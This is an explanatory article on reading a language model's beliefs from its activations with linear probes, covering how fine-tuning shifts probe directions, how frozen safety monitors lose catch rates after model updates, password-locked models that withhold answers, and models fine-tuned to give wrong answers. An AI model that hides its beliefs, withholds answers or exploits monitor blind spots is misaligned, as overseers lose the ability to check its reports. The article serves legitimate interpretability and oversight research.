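# Fine-tuned language models whose beliefs can be read from their activations but do not match what they say

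## What it means to read a belief that a model does not state

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Such a model will normally say that the Earth orbits the Sun, but if a user asks it to play Aristotle, it will say that the Sun orbits the Earth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) starts from this example because it has two possible explanations. The role may have changed only the model's words, or it may also have changed what the model internally represents as true.

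To read a belief that a model does not state, researchers record the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a sentence, and train a small classifier to predict from them whether the sentence is true. When the classifier's prediction conflicts with the model's output, the model appears to represent one thing and state another. Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to some purpose, can produce such conflicts and can also make the classifier more or less accurate. Both effects matter for overseeing a model by looking inside it.

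### Activations, layers and positions

A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network transforms the result. Both steps add to the vector and leave the old contents in the sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as

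h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ−1) + attention's addition + the small network's addition.

An activation, or hidden state, is the vector h at one layer and one token position. It has thousands of entries, and a forty-layer model produces 400 such vectors for a ten-token sentence. The model uses the last layer's vector at the last position to score every possible next token. For example, a good model scores "Louisiana" high and "banana" low after "New Orleans is in" (example from Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*).

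Anyone who reads a belief from a model's activations has to choose which activations to read. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, two prompts that differed in one word. One asked the model to judge the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, and the other the true statement that Toronto is in Canada. They copied activations one at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured how far each one moved the answer towards TRUE. Three groups of activations moved it. The first probably encoded the city. The second was over the statement's last word and full stop, and Marks and Tegmark took it to hold the statement's truth value. The third already held the model's verdict. A classifier that reads the third group would pick up the reply the model is about to give, so it could not reveal a belief that differs from that reply.

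### What fine-tuning and LoRA change

A model computes new activations for every input, but its weights, the billions of numbers inside its layers, stay the same between inputs. Training adjusts these weights. Pre-training does this on an enormous body of text, and fine-tuning continues on a smaller, selected dataset. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, the same sentence can produce different activations afterward, even if it has nothing to do with the fine-tuning data.

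LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. It adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to each original weight matrix W, giving W + BA, and trains only B and A. The rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights, a LoRA of rank 64 trains about 524,000 weights, or 3% as many. Sturgeon and colleagues used rank 64 and 300 in-character questions and answers to fine-tune a model on each historical persona.

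### A linear probe worked by hand

The classifier in question is usually a linear probe. Researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false, run each through the model, record one activation h per statement, and fit a weight vector w and an offset b so that

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

comes out near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. Here w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1, with a score of 0 giving p = 0.5. The direction of w is the truth direction. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted their probes on 800 true and 800 false statements, at each statement's final token. The probe never receives the sentence itself. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the task to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes the claim they are contemplating.

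Marks and Tegmark favour setting w to the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones, which is simple enough to calculate by hand. Suppose activations had two entries instead of thousands, and six statements gave the invented values below. The true statements average (4, 2) and the false ones (1, 1), so w = (3, 1). Setting b = −9 gives the point halfway between the two averages a score of zero.

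| Statement | h | Score | p | Score after a shift | Score after a quarter-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo is in Japan (true) | (3, 2) | 2 | 0.88 | −1 | −12 |
| 2 + 2 = 4 (true) | (4, 3) | 6 | 0.998 | 3 | −14 |
| Paris is not in Peru (true) | (5, 1) | 7 | 0.999 | 4 | −7 |
| Chicago is in Canada (false) | (0, 1) | −8 | 0.0003 | −11 | −12 |
| Hanoi is in Poland (false) | (1, 0) | −6 | 0.002 | −9 | −8 |
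| 61 is larger than 74 (false) | (2, 2) | −1 | 0.27 | −4 | −13 |

With a cut-off at p = 0.5, the probe sorts all six statements correctly. The usual measure of quality, AUROC, does not depend on the cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Here the true statement scores higher in all nine such pairs, so AUROC is 1, whereas guessing would give 0.5.

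### Why a perfect ranking can still miss cases

If the only effect of fine-tuning the toy model is to move every activation by (−1, 0), every score falls by 3, as in the fifth column. AUROC is still 1 because the order of the scores has not changed. But the statement about Tokyo now scores −1, so p = 0.27, and the probe marks it false at the old cut-off. With a shift three times as large, the probe marks all six statements false at that cut-off, and AUROC is still 1.

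Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this on real updates, using probes that flag harmful prompts. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then changed only the model. When Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, went from version 0.1 to version 0.2, AUROC fell only from 0.9776 to 0.9733, but the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 0.738 to 0.365. Other updates raised the probes' scores. In the worst of these, false alarms rose from about 1% to about 15% of harmless prompts, while AUROC again changed by less than 0.006.

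Changing the wording of statements can harm a probe in a similar way, even when the model stays the same. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) covers probes on medical statements in textbook, patient and colloquial language. A threshold tuned on one style did not transfer to another, even where the probe's ranking of statements did. Because AUROC measures only ranking, it does not show how many cases a deployed monitor will miss.

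### Frozen and refitted probes

In the table's last column, fine-tuning has instead rotated every activation by 90 degrees, so that (3, 2) becomes (−2, 3). The old probe's AUROC drops to 0.5, which is chance level. The true and false statements are still as far apart as before, and a new probe with w = (−1, 3) separates them perfectly.

Researchers fit a frozen probe before fine-tuning and apply it unchanged afterwards. It tests whether the model still represents truth in the same place, which is what someone already running a monitor needs to know. A refitted probe is trained anew on the fine-tuned model's activations, and it tests whether any linear readout can still separate true statements from false ones. If the frozen probe does badly and the refitted probe does well, the model still represents the distinction, but in a different place.

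Fine-tuning seems to commonly move the directions that probes read. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four safety-relevant properties, including harmful requests and private information, on two open models. After LoRA fine-tuning, about 43% of the frozen probes lost at least 0.05 AUROC. Merging the LoRA matrices into the original weights made almost no difference. In a check of 42 cases, retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the loss. None of the four properties was factual truth, so this is indirect evidence about truth directions, but it is a good reason not to interpret a frozen probe's failure as the disappearance of a belief.

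Refitting a probe can also introduce errors, because its training labels reflect what is true rather than what the model believes. Suppose fine-tuning has taught a model a falsehood, and the new probe's training set includes that claim, labeled "false". The probe will then be fitted to whatever feature still sets the claim apart, and it may classify as false something the model now treats as true. Sturgeon and colleagues avoid this by refitting on general facts and scoring the claims of interest separately. They also rescale each probe so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, because raw scores from different probes are not comparable.

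### Belief, expression and transparency

"Belief" here means what a model represents as true, as shown by specified measurements, with no claim about consciousness. Sturgeon and colleagues use the word in much the same way, combining probe readings with two behavioural tests that check whether the model stands by a claim when challenged and whether it later reasons from that claim. Expression is what the model outputs, whether free text, a forced choice or a stated confidence. A mismatch occurs when the readout of a belief differs from its expression.

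Epistemic transparency is then the property of a model whose beliefs an observer can read from its internal states reliably enough for a stated use. The use has to be part of the definition. A probe that is good enough to pick which of ten thousand answers a person should check may be far too poor to certify one answer. (In a paper of November 2026, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, use the same phrase for something else, a model openly flagging a conflict between a document and its own knowledge.)

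Transparency in this sense is separate from honesty, and the two can combine in four ways.

| | Output matches the belief | Output departs from the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Belief readable | Probe and output agree. The overseer gains some confirmation. | The probe contradicts the output. The overseer learns something that the text does not contain. |
| Belief unreadable | The output is a good guide, but the overseer cannot check it. | The output misleads, and no internal reading warns of it. |

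The Aristotle role-play belongs in the top right if the probe still scores "the Earth orbits the Sun" as true, and in the top left if the role has changed the belief as well. Agreement in the top left is weaker confirmation than it looks, because a probe that only detected the model's upcoming answer would always agree with it. In the top right, the overseer still has to rule out an error in the probe.

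The overseer cannot tell the two bottom cells apart. Doing so requires other evidence, such as an experimenter's knowledge of which belief they trained into the model.

Fine-tuning can change how clearly a model's activations separate true statements from false ones, or how closely its outputs match that separation. It might make the separation clearer while making the outputs match it less. The model's beliefs would then be easier to read from its activations, but its statements would be less trustworthy. Anyone who claims this has happened has to measure both the probe's accuracy and the outputs, because neither measurement is evidence about the other.

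### Present, used, believed

Three claims need different evidence but are easily conflated: that a probe can find truth in the activations, that the model uses that information, and that the model believes it.

To show that a belief is present in a model's activations, it is roughly enough for a probe to classify fresh statements accurately, provided it has not learned something that merely correlates with truth. The most obvious such confound is how probable the text is. Marks and Tegmark therefore included negated statements, because the country a language model finds most probable after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. In their two sets of negated statements, truth and textual probability correlated at −0.63 and −0.89, so a probe that tracks only probability would get those statements backwards.

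Use requires an intervention. One method, amnesic probing, subtracts from an activation its component along the probe's direction,

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

and lets the model carry on from there. In the toy example the activation for Tokyo, (3, 2), becomes (−0.3, 0.9), and w·h̃ is zero, as it would be for every other statement. If the outputs change, the model was using what the researchers removed. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), a probe recovered how deeply nested a bracket was (correlation 0.67), yet removing that information cost the small model no accuracy on the harder tests. Barez and colleagues warn against leaning too hard on such a null result, since a model may hold a spare copy elsewhere.

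In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a truth probe feature by feature. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model, to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They then split its activations into thousands of features and ranked these in two ways, by how heavily the probe weighted them and by how strongly they affected the model's logit margin, the gap between its scores for "True" and "False". The top 100 features in each ranking shared only 12. Removing 16 shared features flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Much of what the probe read therefore had little effect on the model's answers in this task.

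Even the features that did drive answers do not qualify as beliefs, because they controlled only which word the model gave. On 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", and the answers became no more accurate. Use may also be specific to a task, as in the philosopher Harding's criterion, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses. A model might use truth information when it grades statements and ignore it in conversation. Besides use, Herrmann and Levinstein also require accuracy, coherence and uniformity before they call a representation belief-like.

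Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that a truth direction can arise because false statements tend to appear together. In a corpus of news articles, two claims from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that tracks whether the text so far is reliable will therefore predict the next words better, and in a tiny one-layer model this pressure was enough to produce a linear separation between true and false statements. "True" here means consistent with most of the training data, which isn't a serious problem for reading beliefs, since beliefs can be wrong. A greater concern is that the direction may partly track the kind of text the model is reading. A page of Aristotle might then change the probe's reading without changing what the model believes about astronomy.

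## A small model that answers yes to every question

A probe can contradict a model's answers even when nobody has trained the model to hide anything. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small open chat model from Alibaba, whether each of 1,200 logical conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did, but the model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe on its activations separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964.

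Those two numbers suggest that the model has the correct answers internally but doesn't output them. Villuri and colleagues looked for where the information is lost and found most of it still present one step before the answer.

### The task and the probe

The problems use 30 patterns of deduction, each written for 20 subject areas. For each of the 600 problems, a language model made the true conclusion false with a single edit, usually by reversing a statement's meaning. A few edits only rearranged words. For example, if the premises imply that an application builds and a module counts as tested, the false conclusion is that the module builds and the application counts as tested. Villuri and colleagues also generated 503 false conclusions using fixed rules instead of a language model. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all of these too, and changing the order of YES and NO in the prompt made no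 difference.

The same habit appears on another test. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models about inferences with words like "probably" and "might". On plainly worded questions, Qwen3-0.6B accepted 99.7% of the valid inferences and 97% of the invalid ones. IBM's Granite 3.2 8B leaned toward no and rejected 59% of the valid ones. Only nine models beat chance both on questions where the right answer was Yes and on those where it was No.

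Villuri and colleagues trained their probe on 29 patterns of deduction and tested it on a thirtieth, repeating this for each of the 30 patterns. It scored at least 0.90 on every one. Since the model always answers yes, the probe can't have succeeded by detecting which answer was coming. It could, however, have detected how odd some of the false conclusions sound, because a probe on activations from the conclusion without its premises still reached 0.817. The better evidence comes from false conclusions that keep the same words but swap who does what. On these, the probe reached 0.915 with the premises and only 0.592 without them, so the activations carry information about whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

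### How an offset erases a good ranking

A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final activation h by a fixed vector for that token. The logit margin between YES and NO is therefore

m = u·h,

where u is the vector for YES minus the vector for NO. If the model has to pick one of the two, it picks YES whenever m is above zero. This is the formula of a linear probe, except that the weights come with the model and nobody has to train them.

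The margin was a good probe, ranking valid conclusions above corrupted ones with an AUROC of 0.887. But all 1,200 margins were positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Six invented values show how margins can separate valid from corrupted conclusions even when all of them are positive.

| Conclusion | Margin m | Answer with the cut-off at 0 | Answer with the cut-off at 2.5 |
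|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 3.9 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 3.4 | YES | YES |
| Corrupted | 3.0 | YES (wrong) | YES (wrong) |
| Valid | 2.8 | YES | YES |
| Corrupted | 2.2 | YES (wrong) | NO |
| Corrupted | 2.1 | YES (wrong) | NO |

These margins average 2.9 with a standard deviation of 0.63, a ratio of 4.6. In eight of the nine pairs of a valid and an invalid conclusion, the valid one has the higher margin, so the AUROC is 0.89. But a margin of m makes YES e^m times as probable as NO, so even at the lowest margin YES is about eight times as probable. The model therefore answers YES all six times and gets three right. With a cut-off of 2.5, it would get five right.

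This shift occurs in the model's own output. In the earlier example, the same kind of shift made the toy probe's cut-off wrong but left its ranking intact.

### Moving the threshold

Villuri and colleagues made the same repair on the real margins. They fitted a single cut-off on 29 patterns and applied it to the thirtieth. The cut-off was about 2.93 each time, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81.0%. Placing the cut-off at the median margin worked equally well, but that requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid, which a user may not know.

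Four worked examples in the prompt did about as well, with 81.4% accuracy. They moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, while AUROC hardly changed (0.880 before, 0.893 after). The examples reordered the trials somewhat (the rank correlation between the old and new margins was 0.79), but they mainly shifted the margins relative to the cut-off. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%. No cut-off on the original margins reaches that accuracy, so the reasoning probably added computation.

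The offset depends heavily on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues varied the wording of the question, the answer labels and their order across five models. In the 90 set-ups whose labels had a natural meaning, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93), and beyond about two standard deviations every model was at chance. Part of this fall is arithmetic, because margins that all lie on one side of zero always score 50% on a balanced test. But the margin's AUROC varied far less than accuracy did when the prompt changed, which does not follow from arithmetic. Because the offset changes with the prompt, a cut-off fitted to one wording can fail on another. Where the offsets of two wordings differed by two standard deviations, a transferred cut-off gave only 63% to 75% accuracy.

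The fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chat model rewards agreeable answers, but it did not create the gap. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B already answered YES almost every time, with an offset of 2.6 standard deviations and a margin AUROC of 0.91. The base version of the 4B model had almost no offset and scored 91.4%. It is unclear whether fine-tuning widened the gap in the small model, because the base and chat versions need different prompt formats and the format alone shifts the offset.

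### Miscalibration, concealment and absence

When a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues compare the margin with a probe to find out why.

| Diagnosis | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration: the ranking reaches the output, but the cut-off is in the wrong place | High | High | A fitted cut-off or a better prompt |
| Concealment: the activations carry the verdict, but the margin does not | Near 0.5 | High | Access to activations |
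| Absence: no linear readout finds a verdict | Low | Low | Neither |

"Concealment" here means only that the direction u, along which the model reads out its answer, does not capture information that another direction would. It does not imply intention.

Qwen3-0.6B is mostly a case of miscalibration, with a little concealment on top. The difference between its probe and its margin, 0.964 − 0.887, or 0.076 before rounding, is the part that a new cut-off can't recover. It shrinks in larger models:

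| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free-form answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Margin AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe minus margin | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The drop in free-form accuracy at 8B has a duller cause. In 113 of its 1,200 responses the model wrote neither YES nor NO.

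An audit like this is useful only if it can also return a null result, so Villuri and colleagues tested it on a maze task. An ant makes a series of moves on a grid, and the model judges a statement about where it ends up. Each false position is the true end point of some other path, so the statement alone doesn't reveal whether it is true, and a probe given only the statement scored exactly 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six steps, the margin reached 0.538 and the probe 0.581, both close to chance. On paths of two or three steps, they reached 0.587 and 0.704. That gap of 0.118 is larger than on the logic task, even though the model was much worse at the maze, so the concealed share isn't always as small as the logic results suggest.

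None of these tests produced a clear case of concealment, in which the probe would be strong and the margin would be at chance. When the answer labels were arbitrary letters, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one arrangement. The model had apparently attached the letters to the wrong verdicts, so it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards, which changing the cut-off cannot correct.

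Models deliberately trained to withhold answers should be a better test of concealment. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) examined a version of Gemma-2-9B that answers properly only when the prompt contains a password. A detector using the model's activations distinguished answers it was withholding from answers it didn't know with an AUROC of 0.892. Features available without internal access reached 0.845, and combining the two reached 0.929. On a second altered model, the external features did slightly better than the activations, with 0.860 compared to 0.848. Adding the activations improved detection in both cases, but by much less than a comparison with chance would suggest.

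Villuri and colleagues used synthetic problems in English and models of at most 8 billion weights, and they leave open whether natural tasks would give the same results, which there is some reason to doubt. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained probes to pick the right option on ordinary benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit popular misconceptions, the probes were about 20 percentage points more accurate than the answers of two 7B and 8B models. On most tests of factual knowledge, the probes had almost no advantage. Park and colleagues found that the models represent the correct option and their own choice along different directions. Adjusting the activations to align the two raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%.

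That looks more like concealment than miscalibration. However, Park and colleagues compared their method with two other interventions but not with a fitted correction to the answer scores, so some of the gap may still be an offset in those scores. For instance, about half of the questions about social bias call for the option "undetermined", but Llama chose it only 13% to 27% of the time.

### When the model writes the answer itself

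The length and style of a one-word answer can't reveal whether it is right, but most research on probes for errors and hallucinations uses longer answers, whose length and style can. Villuri and colleagues had models write out the conclusions themselves, then compared probes with ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it was complete. When keywords decided which answers counted as correct, the text features scored 0.870 and the probes 0.856. When two strong language models judged correctness instead, the text features did clearly better for the 4B model, scoring 0.947 against 0.818 under strict grading. Adding the probe to the text features brought no improvement. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are visible in the text.

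Other groups have found similar shortcuts. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that response length alone often matches or beats more elaborate hallucination detectors. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a popular benchmark whose prompts contain both a correct and a false answer, just by comparing the texts of the answers. On another benchmark, where models answered freely, the text comparison did no better than chance, but trained probes still reached about 0.91. So surface features explain much of the published success of probes, but not all of it.

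Surface features such as length sometimes explain very little of a probe's performance. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a probe that detects whether an answer sticks to its source documents. On the RAGTruth benchmark, the probe scored 0.894 and length alone scored 0.664. When the probe had to compare answers of similar length, its score fell only to 0.881. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found all 22 of their methods near chance on the same benchmark, possibly because they had only 400 examples from it for training.

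### Older claims that models know more than they show

Whether models know more than they show depends on what counts as showing. Judged by the answers it picks, Qwen3-0.6B plainly knows more than it shows on the logic task. But if everything in the model's output scores counts, the gap is 0.076 in AUROC for the smallest model and almost nothing at 8B. A probe that beats a model's answers is therefore weak evidence of hidden knowledge unless it also beats the margin with a fitted cut-off (or, for models taught false facts, their multiple-choice probabilities) and, for longer answers, the visible text.

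Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) had already argued in *Cognitive Dissonance* that such disagreements are rarely lies. They compared probes with the probabilities that two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, gave to possible answers, and sorted the disagreements into three kinds. In confabulation, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. In "deception", which they put in quotation marks because they don't claim the model intends to deceive, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. In heterogeneity, the model and the probe each do better on different sets of questions.

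Confident contradictions were rare on two of Liu and colleagues' three datasets. The probes' advantage came largely from better calibration, meaning that answers a probe gave 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. The probes had also been trained on many labelled examples, while the models had been given none. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs, its answers scored 6.9 and 4.0 points higher than the probe on the original model on two datasets and 1.7 points lower on the third.

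The exception was CREAK, a set of true and false assertions, where "deception" was common. GPT-J's own answers were 50.4% accurate there, and the probe's were 71.0% accurate. Given the Qwen3-0.6B result, an accuracy so close to 50% suggests that GPT-J may also have had an offset toward one answer. Liu and colleagues compared accuracies, not rankings, so their results can't show whether it did, but they expected a better prompt to change the results, especially on CREAK.

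An offset can't explain the results of Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, because their measure has no cut-off. For each question they collected up to 1,000 distinct answers from the model, added the correct one if it was missing, and computed

K = the share of (correct, incorrect) answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher.

Across three models of 7 to 9 billion weights, K computed from a probe's scores was on average 40% higher than the highest K from any of several scores based on the model's output probabilities. It was 57% higher for Gemma and 14% higher for Llama.

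One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012. When asked to judge each candidate answer, it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score. The probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", above all the wrong ones. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

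This is the best evidence here for knowledge that doesn't reach the output, but the comparison is uneven in the way Liu and colleagues warned about, because the probe was trained on about 2,000 questions and the output-based scores had no training. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) trained both methods on a different task, predicting when an irrelevant detail would disturb a model's confidence in a physics answer. A probe reached 0.760 and a classifier using only the uncertainty of the model's next token reached 0.727, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Nobody has yet run a comparison with both methods trained on the questions from *Inside-Out*.

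Later work from overlapping teams suggests that much of this hidden knowledge is hard to recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, counted a fact as stored if a model could complete it in its original Wikipedia context. By that test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall 25% to 33% of them when asked in other ways. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that switching reasoning on produced correct answers that 100 attempts without it had missed. Reasoning may therefore let a model state an answer that otherwise only a probe could find.

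## Models fine-tuned on wrong answers and on right ones

After fine-tuning on a few hundred question-answer pairs, a linear probe can separate a model's activations almost perfectly, but that doesn't mean the model's beliefs have become easier to read. In the most striking case, the probe could have succeeded without detecting anything about truth. Training on correct answers gives better evidence, but the model's beliefs also seem to change, and its answers mostly improve too.

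### A near-perfect probe after training on wrong answers

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune two versions of each of five open models with 1.4 to 9 billion weights. The "honest" version was trained on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the "dishonest" version on plausible wrong answers, with the same settings and amount of data. Zolfaghari then averaged each text's activations over its tokens and trained a probe to tell the two versions' activations apart.

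In the original models, the best layer had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.84. After fine-tuning, four of the five models reached 1.000 within their first three layers, and the smallest, Pythia-1.4B, reached 0.9997. Fine-tuning seems to have made the difference between right and wrong answers much easier to read from the activations.

However, the two numbers measure different things. Before fine-tuning, both classes came from one model, so the probe could only use differences between the correct and the wrong answers. After fine-tuning, each class came from a different model, so the probe could identify the "dishonest" class by either its wrong answers or the effects of that model's LoRA weights.

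A constant offset would be enough. Suppose the honest version adds a vector a to every activation and the dishonest version adds a vector b:

h(honest) = h + a,  h(dishonest) = h + b.

If the offsets are large compared with the normal spread of activations, a probe along a − b identifies the version whatever the text is about. In the toy example with six statements, the second entry of h ranged from 0 to 3. With a = (0, 10) and b = (0, −10), that entry ranges from 10 to 13 in one version and from −10 to −7 in the other. A probe on it separates the versions with an AUROC of 1, although it treats "Tokyo is in Japan" and "Chicago is in Canada" alike.

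Zolfaghari checked whether LoRA fine-tuning itself leaves differences that a probe can detect. Zolfaghari trained two more versions of each of the five models, each on a random subset of data unrelated to the honest/dishonest distinction. A probe distinguished the two versions with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. The main experiment could therefore have produced its near-perfect score even if the honest and dishonest versions represented truth identically.

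Zolfaghari argues that the fingerprint and the honesty direction are largely separate, because the average cosine similarity between them was below 0.05 for every model (0 means perpendicular). This is weak evidence, because the control measured how one particular pair of LoRAs differs, and another pair may differ along another direction. Two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular anyway in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the honesty direction could still be the fingerprint of its own pair. Removing the control fingerprint also raised the honesty probe's log-loss, a measure of how far its probabilities are from the labels, by 4% to 23%.

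The study's other controls test whether the text of the answers explains the result. Length alone scored 0.49 to 0.52 and variety of vocabulary 0.58 to 0.59, so neither explains it. The probe also transferred from TruthfulQA to questions from MMLU, a collection of school and college exam questions, scoring at least 0.99 on four models and 0.91 on Pythia. But the MMLU activations came from the same pairs of models, so a fingerprint would have transferred too.

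The probe failed when Zolfaghari reworded the questions by replacing words, restructuring sentences, or translating them into another language and back. AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, with 106 questions for each method. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction is tied to the wording of the training questions, but it would be odd for a direction that works on college physics questions to fail on reworded TruthfulQA questions. The LoRAs may be the reason. Zolfaghari had lost the original computing environment, and the LoRA settings in this test may differ from those in the main experiment. A probe that had learned features specific to one pair of LoRAs could easily fail on another pair. Neither explanation supports the idea that the probe reads a belief.

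Steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations while it writes, didn't establish whether the direction controls honesty. If it did, pushing the honest version one way should have produced more wrong answers and pushing it the other way fewer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a moderate push either way raised the share of answers scored as wrong from 53% to 78% or 80%. But the sampled outputs were mostly single words or fragments repeated dozens of times, and automatic scores based on comparison with reference answers mean little for such text. In the other models, the effects were small compared with the noise from using 60 questions per setting. Zolfaghari draws no causal conclusion from these results.

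Zolfaghari also does not claim that the dishonest models still represent the right answers internally. The study uses the term "synthetic dishonesty" for behavior produced by rewarding wrong answers in training, and it did not check whether a representation of the right ones survived. Its most useful result is the fingerprint, which any experiment comparing activations from two fine-tuned models needs to rule out.

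### Traces that carry information about the training

A fingerprint can contain more than the mere fact that two sets of weights differ. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) covers 33 models that researchers had deliberately trained on narrow material, such as false facts, risky financial advice or a secret word. The method compares each model with its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts. At each of the first five token positions it computes

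δ = average of (h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning).

δ often revealed the fine-tuning topic, even though the web texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on false claims about baking, translating δ into words gave "Culinary" and "masterful". An AI agent with access to these differences identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and specific details more than 30 times as well.

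So narrow fine-tuning makes it easier to read from a model what its training data was about. This is useful to an auditor, but it doesn't show which claims the model believes. This trace of the training data seems to come from overfitting to a single subject. Mixing ordinary pre-training text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, although some models then learned the intended material less well.

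Activations can also indicate when a model learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small Llama model on six sets of facts, one after another. The facts were about famous people under invented names, so the model could not recognise them from pre-training. A probe distinguished names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, including names it had not seen. With LoRA on an 8B model, accuracy was about 85%. When the model learned all six sets mixed together from the start, the probe performed at chance, as expected.

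The probe could still detect the time signal with about 63% accuracy after 30 further passes over all the sets in mixed order. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that differences in the model's confidence did not fully explain the signal. If a study's true statements come from pre-training and its false ones from recent fine-tuning, a probe might separate them by when the model learned them.

### Training models to recognise correct answers

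Studies of training toward correct answers have usually compared a model with itself before and after training, which avoids the problem of two classes from two models. In an early study, *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether one hyperplane, the boundary at which a linear probe switches from "false" to "true", could work for many kinds of task. A probe trained on TruthfulQA alone was 82% accurate there but only 54% accurate on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Probes trained on 41 datasets were about 70% accurate on the same eight, which came from types of task the probes had not seen.

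Liu, Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B-chat to judge whether answers were correct, and applied the frozen probes to it.

| | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe (logistic regression) | 69.2% | 75.2% |
| Frozen probe (difference of averages) | 70.5% | 74.5% |
| The fine-tuned model's own verdicts | – | 77.7% |

The frozen probes gained 5.9 and 4.0 percentage points, which Liu, Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the fine-tuned model was more aware of what is true. But the model had learned to judge truth from the same data as the probes, so the probes may have picked up the verdict it was about to give. Its stated verdicts were also more accurate than either probe, so an overseer would have gained little by reading its activations.

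Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied a case in which a model's readout contradicts its knowledge. A model asked to name a politician born in New York City might answer "Hillary Clinton", even though it gives a different birthplace when asked where she was born. Yang and Jia collected such wrong answers from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, let the models continue writing, and counted how often they took the answer back. The highest rate was 26%, for Llama-3.1-8B, and some rates were below 3%.

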